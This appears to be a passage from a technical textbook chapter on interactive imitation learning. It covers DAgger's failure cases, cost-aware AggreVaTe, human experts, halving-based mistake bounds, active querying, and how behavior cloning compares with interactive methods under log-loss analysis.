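DAgger can do worse than behavior cloning when the learner's model is too simple to fit the expert's answers in all the states it reaches. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) simulated a point-shaped robot that had to reach a target and became four times as heavy in one region of the plane. The expert used a different linear controller in each region, while the learner had a single linear controller for both. The expert's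 episodes avoided the heavy region, and a learner cloned on them matched the expert. Under DAgger, the learner entered the heavy region, had to fit its one controller to the expert's answers from both regions, and never reached the expert's performance.

Laskey and colleagues also prove that the damage can be permanent. Their problem amounts to a fork in the road and three decisions. The expert steers left at the fork, but one time in four the car slides right. The correct action is then "left" twice on the left-hand road and "right" twice on the right-hand road. The learner can represent only "always left" and "always right". On the states it reaches, "always left" is wrong at one decision in six on average, and "always right" at one in three. But if the only initial demonstration includes a slide, the expert's actions are left, right, right, and the learner chooses "always right" because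 it matches two of the three. That policy takes the right-hand road in every round, where the expert gives the same three answers, so the policy never changes. Its regret is 0, because it is the best policy for the states it has seen, and ε_N is 1/3. This happens in a quarter of all runs with one initial demonstration, but in only 1 of 64 with three.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The original experiments of Ross and colleagues used linear models, for which the theory holds best. The first experiment used a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The learner set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then puts it back in the middle. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 expert answers.

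Behavior cloning didn't improve with more of the expert's laps to train on, because those laps were all very similar. According to the textbook chapter, its policy fell off the track three or four times per lap. The chapter also rules out overfitting, since the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error. SMILe's policy still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy, which used the same kind of linear model, almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

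For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner didn't have. The learner chose which of four buttons to press and received 5,000 expert answers in each of 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario covered on stages about 4,250 units long. Cloning again stopped improving. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario had no example of what to do when standing right against one, and often stayed there until time ran out.

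With DAgger, Mario covered 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the early rounds, when Mario gets stuck without the expert and produces thousands of nearly identical examples, whereas an occasional expert action frees it to collect more varied ones. When β shrank by only a tenth per round, progress was slower and hadn't leveled off by round 20.

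The third task was to read handwritten words letter by letter, using each predicted letter as a clue to the next, on a dataset of about 6,600 words. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trained the classifier on its own earlier predictions, reached 85.5 percent. DAgger therefore made about an eighth fewer mistakes than training with correct letters, a much smaller gain than in the racing game. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, not the whole picture as a wrong turn does in the game.

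### Learning what each error costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which is a poor measure when some errors can't be undone. Suppose the road runs along a cliff and no available policy can copy the expert perfectly. One policy drives over the edge at the first decision, then agrees with the expert for the rest of the minute because going straight is the only option at the bottom. Another stays on the road but wobbles at 12 decisions, losing one point each time. DAgger counts 1 error for the first policy and 12 for the second, so training favors the first. The guarantee still holds, but with μ close to 600 it allows a policy to lose every point.

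Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use this example to motivate AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which learns how bad the consequences of actions are as well as which actions the expert prefers. In each episode, the learner drives until a randomly chosen moment. The car then takes one trial action, possibly a bad one, and the expert drives to the end. AggreVaTe records the state, the time, the trial action and the total points lost from then on, called the *cost-to-go*. As in DAgger, each round adds its examples to all the earlier ones. Training then looks for the policy whose actions have the lowest predicted cost-to-go. In the cliff example, the two policies now lose about 600 and 12 points, so training picks the second.

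The proof is the same as for DAgger, except that the loss in each round is the expert's cost-to-go after the policy's action. The result is

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H(ε_class + γ_N),

up to a term for the mixing weight that vanishes as N grows. Here ε_class is the average number of points per decision that the best policy in Π loses on the aggregated data, compared with the best action in each state. The factor μ disappears because every error already counts at its own price.

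This information is slow to collect. A minute of driving gives DAgger 600 answers but gives AggreVaTe only one cost-to-go value. That value also applies to only one action, so if the car tries actions at random, the guarantee weakens with the square root of the number of actions. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. In tasks such as labeling the words of a sentence, a program can often compute the cost-to-go quickly, so this is less of a problem.

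The costs can also mislead, because they are calculated as if the expert will do the rest of the driving. Suppose a short route follows a narrow road between two cliffs and a long route is safe. The expert can drive the short route without trouble, so the expert's cost-to-go on that route is low. A learner that can't drive the narrow road will still choose it and eventually fall off, even if it could have driven the long route safely.

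Ross and Bagnell's alternative for such cases reverses the roles. The expert acts until the random moment and the learner finishes the episode, so the recorded cost reflects the learner's abilities. The guarantee for this version is weak unless the expert visits nearly the same states as the policy being sought, so an expert who always takes the short route gives little help to a learner that needs the long one.

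### When the expert is a person

The theory assumes that the expert's answer in any state is the action it would really take there. A planning program meets this condition easily, but a person may not. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem in training a drone to fly between trees. The pilot's stick movements had no effect on the flight, and if the drone unexpectedly turned toward a tree, the pilot gave the correct answer late. The researchers therefore let the pilot answer afterwards, while the camera images replayed at a third of the original speed. According to the textbook chapter, the drone learned from these answers to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot.

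Laskey and colleagues measured how good such answers are. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy, and answers to 40 of the robot's own attempts to train another, using DAgger. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and the DAgger policies about 40 percent.

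When five of the students later tried to reproduce their own remote-control actions in the answering interface, their answers correlated with the original actions at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for arm extension. Part of the mismatch may come from the equipment, since the students demonstrated with a game controller but answered with a mouse on half-speed video. The DAgger policies also had to fit harder recovery movements, and the study can't separate the effect of those movements from that of the mismatch. Random mistakes by the expert are less of a problem. In a simulated grid world, DAgger still reached the expert's performance when 30 percent of the answers were random.

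Mixing in the expert's actions gives the person some control, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches at every decision, the car seems to respond with a delay, and people change how they steer to compensate. In their driving simulator, DAgger's performance became unstable in later rounds, as β fell from its initial 0.85. They suspect the people's answers got worse, but they didn't test this directly. On a real car with simulated obstacles, DAgger still left the road less often than behavior cloning (once compared with six times), though these tests were too short to settle much. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) lets the expert decide when to intervene, because switching at every decision may make it hard to demonstrate anything.

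DAgger also has to let a bad policy act to find out where it goes wrong. On a physical robot, this is most dangerous in the early rounds, when the policy is worst. *DART* (2017) reports that while training a simulated humanoid to walk, DAgger ran policies that earned 80 percent less reward than the expert. Kelly and colleagues reduced the danger by starting from a policy cloned on 10,000 expert actions, using only simulated obstacles and keeping a safety driver in the car. A larger β would also make the early rounds safer, but it would move the data back toward the expert's states. Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a β that is both safe enough and useful enough.

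## Why a few demonstrations on mistakes can be enough

In DAgger, the expert labels every state the learner reaches, including the many where the learner already acts correctly. An argument from learning theory suggests that far fewer labels could be enough, because a label that contradicts the learner's choice provides much more information than one that confirms it.

### The halving argument

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and its policy is one of a million candidates in the policy class Π. The learner keeps a list of the candidates that agree with every expert answer so far. In each state, it takes the most popular action among the candidates on the list. If that action is wrong, the expert gives the right one, and the learner removes every candidate that would have chosen a different action.

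Each correction removes at least half of the list, because only the candidates that supported the right action remain, and at least as many had supported the wrong one. The expert's own policy is never removed, so the list always contains at least one candidate. If the list starts with a million candidates, a twentieth halving would leave less than one, so the learner can make at most 19 mistakes. In general, the limit is log₂|Π|, rounded down.

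This limit doesn't depend on the number of episodes, their length or how the car responds to a wrong action, so distribution shift doesn't affect it. When an error puts the car in an unfamiliar position, the learner either acts correctly there or eliminates half of its remaining candidates.

Doubling the size of the class raises the limit by only one mistake, but some classes are so large that the limit is still high. A table with a separate entry of "left" or "right" for each of 1,000 positions can represent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, so the limit is 1,000 mistakes, one per position. The learner needs few corrections only if the class is structured so that an answer in one state rules out policies that would go wrong in others.

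### Correction during deployment and frozen policies

By the performance difference lemma, each mistake adds at most μ, the task's recoverability, to the expected loss. If the expert corrects each mistake before the next decision, the total expected loss over all episodes is at most 19μ. For μ = 5, that is 95 points, however many episodes the car drives. This holds even if the policy changes in the middle of an episode, because the lemma adds up the losses one decision at a time.

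Even next to a cliff, where μ is 600, the car goes over the edge at most 19 times. The losses from permanent errors were quadratic because the error rate stayed the same, whereas here each fall reduces the number still possible.

If each correction takes a second to arrive, the car makes ten more decisions with the old policy and may get all of them wrong. This raises the limit to 19 × 11 = 209 mistakes, or 1,045 points.

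Many systems get no corrections after training. The engineer freezes the policy and deploys it, so a mistake that never came up in training can repeat until the episode ends. Let R be the return range, the most that a single episode can lose, which is 600 points for the car. Suppose the learner trains with corrections for N episodes, and the engineer randomly picks one of the N policies the learner had at the start of those episodes.

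1. At most 19 of the N episodes contained a mistake, because every episode with a mistake used up at least one halving.
2. On average, the chosen policy therefore has a chance of at most 19/N of making a mistake in a new episode.
3. Without a mistake, it earns what the expert would have earned. With one, it loses at most R.

The optimality gap is therefore at most 19R/N. After 1,000 training episodes, this bound allows a loss of 11.4 points per episode of deployment, so this learner could lose more in nine episodes than the corrected learner loses in its lifetime. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point per episode takes 11,400 training episodes. Like the bound for behavior cloning, this one doesn't depend on recoverability.

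Rare situations account for the difference. If a certain bend comes up once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 training episodes never include it. A learner with an expert on hand loses at most 5 points for a mistake there and doesn't repeat it in the same state, but a frozen policy can lose up to 600 points every time the bend comes up. A small number of corrections therefore doesn't show that a policy is ready to run alone, which requires a different bound.

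However, the expert doesn't have to answer at every decision to train a policy that will then be frozen. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) restates DAgger's guarantee for a policy picked at random from N rounds and then kept. That policy's gap is at most μH times the average error rate of the N policies, each measured on its own states. Suppose the expert answers one question per episode, at a random moment. By the halving argument, at most 19 answers can still contradict the learner, so the average error rate is at most 19/N and the gap at most 19μH/N. For the car, this bound is 57,000/N, which is five times the bound for full supervision but needs only 1/600 as many answers.

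The expert can also ignore small mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, analyze an expert that takes over only where the learner's action would cost more than a threshold p. They bound the trained policy's gap by

pH + δεH²,

where δ is the share of decisions at which the expert takes over, and ε is the learner's remaining error rate on the states recorded at those takeovers. With H = 600, p = 0.01, δ = 2 percent and ε = 0.1 percent, the neglected mistakes cost at most 6 points and the rest at most 7.2. Behavior cloning with the same ε has a bound of 360. A higher threshold means fewer takeovers but more neglected losses, and the best choice depends on how the costs are distributed. If large costs are rare enough, the quadratic term disappears, apart from logarithmic factors.

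### Demonstrations after a failed episode

The halving learner needs an expert who checks every decision. The expert would do less work by looking only at the result of each episode and stepping in only if it was poor.

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a loop for autonomous helicopters that runs for as long as the learner does clearly worse than the expert. Standard reinforcement learning methods with guarantees deliberately visit states they have little data on, which can destroy a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened when a human pilot explored too aggressively and the rotor head broke apart in the air. Their learner is given the reward function but not how the helicopter responds to the controls. It models this response from expert demonstrations, computes the best policy according to the model and tries it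 out. If the policy's return falls clearly short of the expert's, the learner adds the data from the failed trial to its training set and starts again.

The expert gives all its demonstrations at the beginning, so after a failure the learner adds its own data instead of getting a new demonstration. Abbeel and Ng's proof shows why that is enough. The demonstrations make the model accurate for the expert's policy. In the model, the learner's policy did at least as well as the expert's, so if it does worse in reality, the model must be wrong about something the learner ran into. The new data help correct that error, and the number of such errors is limited.

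Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the loop ends with a policy at most α points worse than the expert. The number of demonstrations and trials is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the horizon and 1/α. According to *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), the guarantee requires on the order of 1/α³ expert demonstrations and 1/α⁵ interactions with the environment. The constants are so large that, for a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 decisions and a tolerance of one point, Abbeel and Ng's explicit formula gives about 17 trillion demonstrations at 95 percent confidence. The formula shows how the requirement grows, but it isn't useful for planning an experiment.

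In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) had the expert demonstrate the task after an episode only if it believed it would have done better than the learner. The demonstration begins from the same starting state as the episode, but it might not pass through the state in which the learner went wrong. As in Abbeel and Ng's setting, the learner plans with a model, but it also has to learn the rewards, which it observes both in its own episodes and in the demonstrations.

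Walsh and colleagues prove that the learner needs only a polynomial number of useful demonstrations, meaning ones that beat its own attempt by more than a set tolerance. This holds if some algorithm can learn the environment's dynamics and rewards with a limited number of wrong predictions. The condition comes from Littlestone's 1987 mistake-bound model, which counts errors as the halving argument does. In each episode, one of three things is likely to happen: the learner runs into something its model gets wrong, it does about as well as the expert, or the expert's demonstration contains something the model gets wrong. Since the learner's model can make only a limited number of wrong predictions, the learner does about as well as the expert in nearly all episodes.

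Their example of a combination lock shows how much more a learner can gain from a demonstration than from a failed attempt. A lock with 20 two-way switches has about a million settings. A failed attempt rules out only one of them, while a demonstration shows one that works. If some switches don't matter, the learner starts by assuming that they all do, and each further useful demonstration removes at least one unnecessary condition, so the learner needs at most 20 demonstrations in total.

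Learners also needed few demonstrations in Walsh and colleagues' experiments. A simulated taxi learned to pick up and deliver passengers on a five-by-five grid from 4 to 7 demonstrations. A Lego robot needed 5 demonstrations for a physical version of the task when it started with information about how walls affected its movements, and 10 when it had to learn that too. These learners also had the list of conditions that might matter, which kept their policy classes small and well structured.

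### Learners that ask when they are uncertain

If nobody is watching the learner, it has to decide when to request a demonstration. The halving learner could request one whenever the candidate policies on its list disagree. It would then make no mistakes, because the expert's policy is on the list, so when all the candidates agree, they agree with the expert.

The number of questions can be very large, though. Suppose one of the million candidates always drives straight on, and each of the others turns in exactly one state, which is different for each candidate. A learner that asks whenever the candidates disagree may ask 999,999 questions, each of which eliminates one candidate. With an expert who points out mistakes, the same learner would drive straight everywhere and err at most once, because a correction in one state identifies the right candidate.

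An uncertain learner learns more from a question that splits the candidates more evenly. Suppose the only unknown is the distance at which the expert starts to brake, with 1,000 possible values. Asking about the middle of the remaining range finds the value in 10 questions, while randomly chosen examples rarely fall close enough to the boundary to help. This is called *active learning*, and it usually assumes a supply of unlabeled examples from the distribution on which the learner will be tested. In imitation learning, those examples would come from the distribution of states the expert visits, which nobody can sample without the expert.

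Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, avoid this problem with a simulator. Their algorithm, RAIL, runs the current policy in the simulator to generate states and lets an active learning method choose which of them to show to the expert. The answers train the next policy, and the procedure repeats H times. If the active method needs N_a(ε) answers to reach an error rate of ε, then RAIL needs about

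H · N_a(ε/H³)

answers for a gap of at most ε points. The result assumes a deterministic expert whose policy is in the class. In favorable classes, N_a grows only with log(1/ε), so the total is of the order of H·log(H³/ε). The classical analysis of passive imitation gives H³/ε, although sharper analyses of behavior cloning have since lowered that figure. With H = 600 and ε = 1, the two expressions are about 11,500 and 216 million, leaving out constants.

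In practice, Judah and colleagues used a version that asks one question at a time. It trains five policies on resampled data, then asks about a state that the learner is likely to visit and where the policies disagree. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, this version reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 questions, while passive imitation needed about 100 to get close. Learners that ignored how likely a state was did poorly because they wasted questions on poles that had already tipped too far to recover.

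RAIL can practice in a simulator and start again after each failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) considers a learner that gets only one continuous run. For instance, a sales assistant who has lost a client can't restart the relationship. The expert may also act at random, so an unexpected answer makes a candidate less probable but doesn't rule it out.

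Their learner gives every candidate a probability, updates it after each expert action, and considers only the most probable candidates when choosing what to do. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these candidates assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the expert. If one candidate steers left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another steers each way with probability 0.5, the learner steers left with probability 0.5, steers right with probability 0.3, and asks the expert with probability 0.2.

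Let w be the probability that the learner initially gives the expert's true policy, and let α be the threshold for taking a candidate seriously. The true policy stays among the serious candidates throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. If θ_t is the probability of asking at decision t, then

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner may go on asking forever, but less and less often. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which would be very unlikely with the expert in control remain unlikely with the learner, so the method suits tasks in which a mistake can't be undone.

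This protection comes with a much weaker bound than halving. For a million equally likely candidates, two actions and α = w/100, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10³¹. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible, but the actual numbers in their toy test were far lower. A travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, and the learner had 531,441 candidate policies. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4 percent of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left. Halving would make at most 19 mistakes with a class of this size, but only if the expert's answers never varied.

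*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari et al., 2023) also allows for a noisy expert. It compares the learner with the policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. The *margin* in a state is the probability of that action minus the probability of the next most likely one, so an expert who steers left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent has a margin of 0.8. With two actions, the learner estimates the signed margin, whose sign shows which action is more likely, and uses the expert's answers so far to calculate how far off the estimate could be. If the estimate is 0.6 and could be off by 0.2, the sign is certain and the learner doesn't ask. If it could be off by 0.7, the sign could be wrong, so the learner asks.

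Suppose the margin is always more than m along the path of the noise-free policy, and the learner has F candidate functions for each decision. The expert may still be unsure in states that only the learner reaches, as a human driver might be in an unfamiliar emergency. Under these assumptions, the total loss over all episodes is at most about H²·log F/m², and the number of questions is at most about d times that bound. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The *eluder dimension* d is the length of the longest sequence of states in which a learner can still be wrong about each new state after getting the earlier ones nearly right. It is small for linear functions but can be almost as large as F.

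Sekhari and colleagues show that a learner sometimes needs to ask many questions. For a million separate decisions, there is a class of 1,000 candidates in which any learner that asks fewer than 1,000 questions makes, on some problem, at least 1,000 more errors than the best policy. With a class of that size, the halving learner would make at most 9 mistakes if the expert answered consistently and reported every mistake. Noise explains part of the difference, but a difference can also arise without noise, as with the million candidates that each turn in one state. The halving argument needs few demonstrations mostly because the expert finds the mistakes, so the learner doesn't have to ask questions to find them.

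### When the argument breaks down

Halving limits only the number of mistakes that someone corrects. If the supervisor catches each mistake with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the limit on the expected number of mistakes doubles to 38. A kind of mistake that the supervisor never notices can recur indefinitely. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2009) tested a weaker arrangement, in which a person watched a simulated car and chose demonstrations that seemed likely to improve it, but couldn't correct errors the car had already made. After 1,300 demonstrations, the person saw little further improvement, and the car still had a collision rate of 2.7 percent. Letting the learner decide when to ask for demonstrations is also risky. In Judah and colleagues' pole-balancing test, a learner that asked only when its confidence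 was low became confident too early and stopped improving.

The expert must also be consistent, because a single wrong answer permanently removes the true policy from the list. If 1 percent of corrections are wrong, there is a 17 percent chance of this happening within 19 corrections. Keeping a probability for each policy instead of a list solves the problem but requires more questions, as Cohen and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues describe.

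Noise is an even bigger problem for passive imitation. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some tasks require on the order of 2^H recorded demonstrations from a noisy expert, even with a margin of more than 1/4 at every state the noise-free policy visits. An expert who picks the right action three times out of four makes 20 right decisions in a row in only 0.3 percent of episodes, so recordings rarely include the states at the end of a faultless run. An interactive learner can reach those states itself and ask the expert about the same decision in several episodes until the noise averages out.

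Finally, the class has to contain the expert's policy. In Li and Zhang's example with only "always left" and "always right", the expert's answers eliminate both candidates within two episodes, and the learner has no policy left to follow. Judah and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case by adding ε*H³ to the gap, where ε* is the lowest error rate the class can achieve on the hardest states RAIL might meet. For the car, even an ε* of one in a million adds 216 points.

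A larger class is more likely to contain the expert, and the limit on mistakes grows slowly with the size of the class. Going from a million candidates to a billion billion raises the limit only from 19 to 59. But the halving learner has to compute every remaining candidate's action at every decision, which no computer can do for all the settings of a neural network's weights. Judah and colleagues' five policies are a practical substitute, but all five can agree on an action that the expert would never take.

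## When passive demonstrations do as well, and how the cost is counted

An interactive learner takes up much of an expert's time, so its guarantees are useful only if demonstrations recorded in the same time would produce a worse policy. In some problems, recorded demonstrations do at least as well, either because asking the expert questions can't help or because behavior cloning does much better than the classical bound suggests. The comparison also depends on whether the engineer pays the expert by the episode or by the answer.

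### When every state needs its own answer

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied the smallest gap that any method can guarantee with N episodes of help from the expert. A passive learner gets N recordings, while an interactive learner acts in N episodes itself and can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches. The set of states S is finite, and the right action in one state gives no information about any other. The expert's choice may also change during the episode, so an answer at decision 300 doesn't help in the same state at decision 301. The learner therefore has to learn |S|·H unrelated actions, one for each state at each of the H decisions in an episode.

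For any method, passive or interactive, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in which the average gap is at least about

|S|H²/N

points, or about H if that is smaller. As long as the learner takes the expert's action, the next state comes up at random from a fixed distribution, with one common state and several rare ones that each have a probability of 1/(N + 1). Any other action leads to a dead end that earns nothing.

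Suppose there are ten rare states, two actions and 1,000 recordings, and at each decision the car has a 1 percent chance of being in one of the rare states. For any given rare state and decision, there is a 37 percent chance that no recording shows the car in that state at that decision, in which case the learner has to guess. The learner loses 8.7 points on average over 100 decisions and 32.8 over 200, nearly four times as many.

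Questions don't help, because a learner enters the dead end as soon as it departs from the expert's action, and the expert's answers there give no information about the other states. The learner gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as N recordings. Behavior cloning also comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. For a deterministic expert, the cloned policy's average error rate on the expert's states is at most 4|S|/(9N), and multiplying this by H² bounds the gap at the same order as the lower bound.

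In these problems, the learner cannot recover from an error. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, studied the case where recoverability μ is small. An interactive learner can then reduce its error rate on the states it visits to about |S|/N, which gives a gap of about μ|S|H/N. Up to logarithmic factors, no interactive method can do better in the worst case. For the car, with H = 600 and μ = 5, this gap is 120 times smaller than |S|H²/N.

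Passive learners still face the quadratic bound, even with μ = 1. The proof adds a single action that leads out of the dead end. The expert never enters the dead end, so the recordings don't include this action. With at least H actions to choose from, a learner that guesses may well spend the rest of the episode without finding it, whereas an interactive learner can ask the expert which action to take.

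Knowing how the car responds to its controls can replace some of the questions to the expert. The 2020 paper's method for this case, MIMIC-MD, asks no questions and divides the recordings into two halves. It copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the first half. For the other states, it uses the known dynamics to choose a policy whose visits to them match those in the second half. The gap is then at most about |S|H^1.5/N, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about 2.8 instead of 4.

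### Log loss and whole episodes

A table of unrelated entries is a poor model of a neural network, which uses the same weights in every state. Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning for any finite policy class Π and obtained a much better guarantee. Their version of cloning picks the policy that minimizes the *log loss*, the sum of

log(1/π(a|s))

over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.

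The probability P that the policy would choose all H recorded actions of an episode in the recorded states is the product of its probabilities for the individual actions. The log losses of those decisions therefore add up to log(1/P). Minimizing this total over the training episodes selects the policy most likely to reproduce the expert's whole episodes, even though the loss is computed one decision at a time.

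Suppose a steering policy gives the right action a probability of 99 percent in every state. Its most probable action is always right, so a mistake count based on that action is zero. But if the policy draws its actions at random from these probabilities, it matches the expert for 600 decisions in a row only 0.24 percent of the time. The log loss reflects this, adding up to about 6 per episode. In general, a policy with an average log loss of L per expert episode follows the expert to the end with a probability of at least e^(−L), so an average of 0.05 guarantees at least 95 percent.

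Foster and colleagues prove that after n recordings of an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the gap is at most

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/p)/n,

where R is the return range, p is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the logarithm is natural. The expert's policy has to be in Π. The proof compares the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes, but a shorter argument gives the same result with a better constant:

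1. The expert's own policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1, so its log loss is zero. The policy that training picks must also have a log loss of zero, so it matches every recorded decision.
2. Let q be the probability that some candidate policy departs from the expert at least once in an expert episode. The chance that it matches all n recordings is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn).
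3. If q is larger than log(|Π|/p)/n, that chance is below p/|Π|. Added up over all the candidates, the chance that any such policy matches every recording is at most p.
4. Otherwise, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most a share log(|Π|/p)/n of episodes. It earns the expert's return in the others and loses at most R in these, so the gap is at most R·log(|Π|/p)/n.

If every policy in Π is deterministic, counting mistakes works as well as log loss, because a policy that matches every recording has a count of zero. Log loss matters most for policies that output probabilities.

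With a million candidates, R = 600 and 1,000 recordings, the short argument limits the gap to 10.1 points with 95 percent confidence, and limits the average gap over all possible sets of recordings to 8.9 points. The bound for a learner trained with corrections for 1,000 episodes and then frozen was 11.4 points. Having an expert check every decision in the learner's episodes therefore gives no better guarantee for the finished policy than recording the expert for the same number of episodes.

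### How this fits with the quadratic bound

The classical bound of εH² is still correct. It limits how much a policy with a given error rate ε can lose, whereas Foster and colleagues study how well a policy trained on n demonstrations performs.

Very different policies can also have the same ε. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert in 1 percent of expert episodes, each 600 decisions long. It can lose at most 600 points in each of those episodes, or 6 points on average across all episodes. If it disagrees only once in each of them, ε is 1 in 60,000 and εH² is also 6. If it disagrees at every decision in them, ε is 1 percent and εH² is 3,600, though the average loss still can't exceed 6 points. The new analysis avoids this overestimate by bounding the share of episodes with a disagreement without converting it to an error rate per decision.

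Examples that reach the classical bound also assume a learner that cloning wouldn't produce. In Cliff, the learner sometimes takes the wrong action in the starting state, but every recording shows the right action there. Rajaraman and colleagues make this point about Ross and Bagnell's original example, where behavior cloning has zero gap after one demonstration. The example proves that a policy with error rate ε can lose εH² points, but not that cloning needs many demonstrations to avoid the loss.

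Quadratic growth can return without realizability. The log-loss guarantee depends on it, as does the short proof, whose first step needs a candidate with a log loss of zero. (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) examines learners that can represent only the values of actions.)

### Sharing parameters across time steps

The horizon H doesn't appear explicitly in Foster and colleagues' bound, but it can affect the bound through R or log|Π|. R equals H if each decision can earn a point, but it is 1 however long the episode lasts if the only reward is one point for completing the task.

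The size of the class depends on whether the learner uses the same policy throughout the episode. Suppose Π₁ is the set of policies available for a single decision. A learner that uses one of them for the whole episode has |Π₁| candidates. One that can choose a different policy for each decision, as in forward training, has |Π₁|^H, and the logarithm of this number is H·log|Π₁|. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, the bounds are:

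| The learner's policy | Up to one point per decision | One point per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every decision | H·log\|Π₁\|/n | log\|Π₁\|/n |
| A separate one for each decision | H²·log\|Π₁\|/n | H·log\|Π₁\|/n |

The lower-left entry agrees with the earlier tabular results. With |S| states and |A| actions, log|Π₁| is |S|·log|A|, so the bound is |S|H²·log|A|/n, which differs from Rajaraman and colleagues' bound only by the factor log|A|. The quadratic growth in H in their bound comes from having to learn each decision separately.

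The 2021 paper had already found the same effect for experts that choose actions by a linear formula with d features. The bound for cloning is about dH²/N when the formula's weights can differ between decisions, but a suitable passive learner has a bound of about dH/N when the weights stay the same. Rajaraman and colleagues explain that with shared weights, each recording provides H examples for the same classifier.

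Most neural-network policies share their weights in this way, so the first row of the table describes them better. But a longer task may also require a more complicated policy. An hour of driving includes junctions and roadworks that a minute of lane keeping doesn't, and a policy class large enough to handle them has a larger log|Π₁|. Long tasks may therefore still need more demonstrations than short ones, even though the bounds show that length alone doesn't cause quadratic growth.

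### A limit for interactive learners too

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on a gap of order H/n in general, even if the expert answers at every decision in n episodes, the class contains only two policies, and μ is 1. The proof uses a problem in which the state stays the same throughout an episode.

For example, suppose each episode takes place on one of two roads, and the second road comes up once in n episodes on average. The learner knows what to do on the first road, but on the second it doesn't know which of two actions earns the point. There is about a 37 percent chance that the second road never comes up in n training episodes. The learner then has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, which happens half the time, it loses H points whenever the second road comes up. Its average gap is therefore at least about 0.18·H/n.

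A single wrong action loses only one point here, but a frozen policy repeats it for the whole episode. During training, the interactive learner has no advantage over the passive one, because neither can choose to practice on a road that hasn't come up.

This is compatible with interaction helping in the tabular setting when errors are recoverable. Interaction reduces the gap there from quadratic to linear, whereas parameter sharing makes it linear without any queries to the expert.

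Interaction can still help a lot in particular problems, even with shared parameters. For example, a side road might have 20 junctions, where the expert's choice of left or right at each one depends on which of a million policies it follows. The expert never takes the side road, so recordings don't include these choices. An interactive learner that drives there can identify the policy from 20 answers. But most tasks don't have such an easy way to identify the policy, and such examples don't show that interaction helps in general.

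### Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon affects the gap in two tasks: Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They cloned trained controllers from recordings of different lengths, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes weren't worth more in total. For a given number of recordings, longer episodes did not produce a noticeably larger gap on either task.

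That agrees with the bound, but it is weak evidence that cloning is enough for harder tasks, since Spencer and colleagues argue that standard simulated benchmarks are too easy. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and in theory cloning can fail much more severely with those.

### Paying by the answer

The H/n limit counts episodes, so an episode with one expert answer counts as much as an episode with 600, and asking fewer questions per episode doesn't lower the total. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) instead counts the states for which the expert supplies an action. A recorded state-action pair costs 1 unit, so a full recording costs H. An answer in a state the learner has reached costs C units, where C is at least 1 because asking interrupts the expert or requires a special interface.

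Their algorithm, STAGGER, short for State-wise DAgger, repeats three steps:

1. Let the learner drive an episode with its current policy.
2. Pick one state from the episode at random and ask the expert for its action there.
3. Update the policy before starting the next episode.

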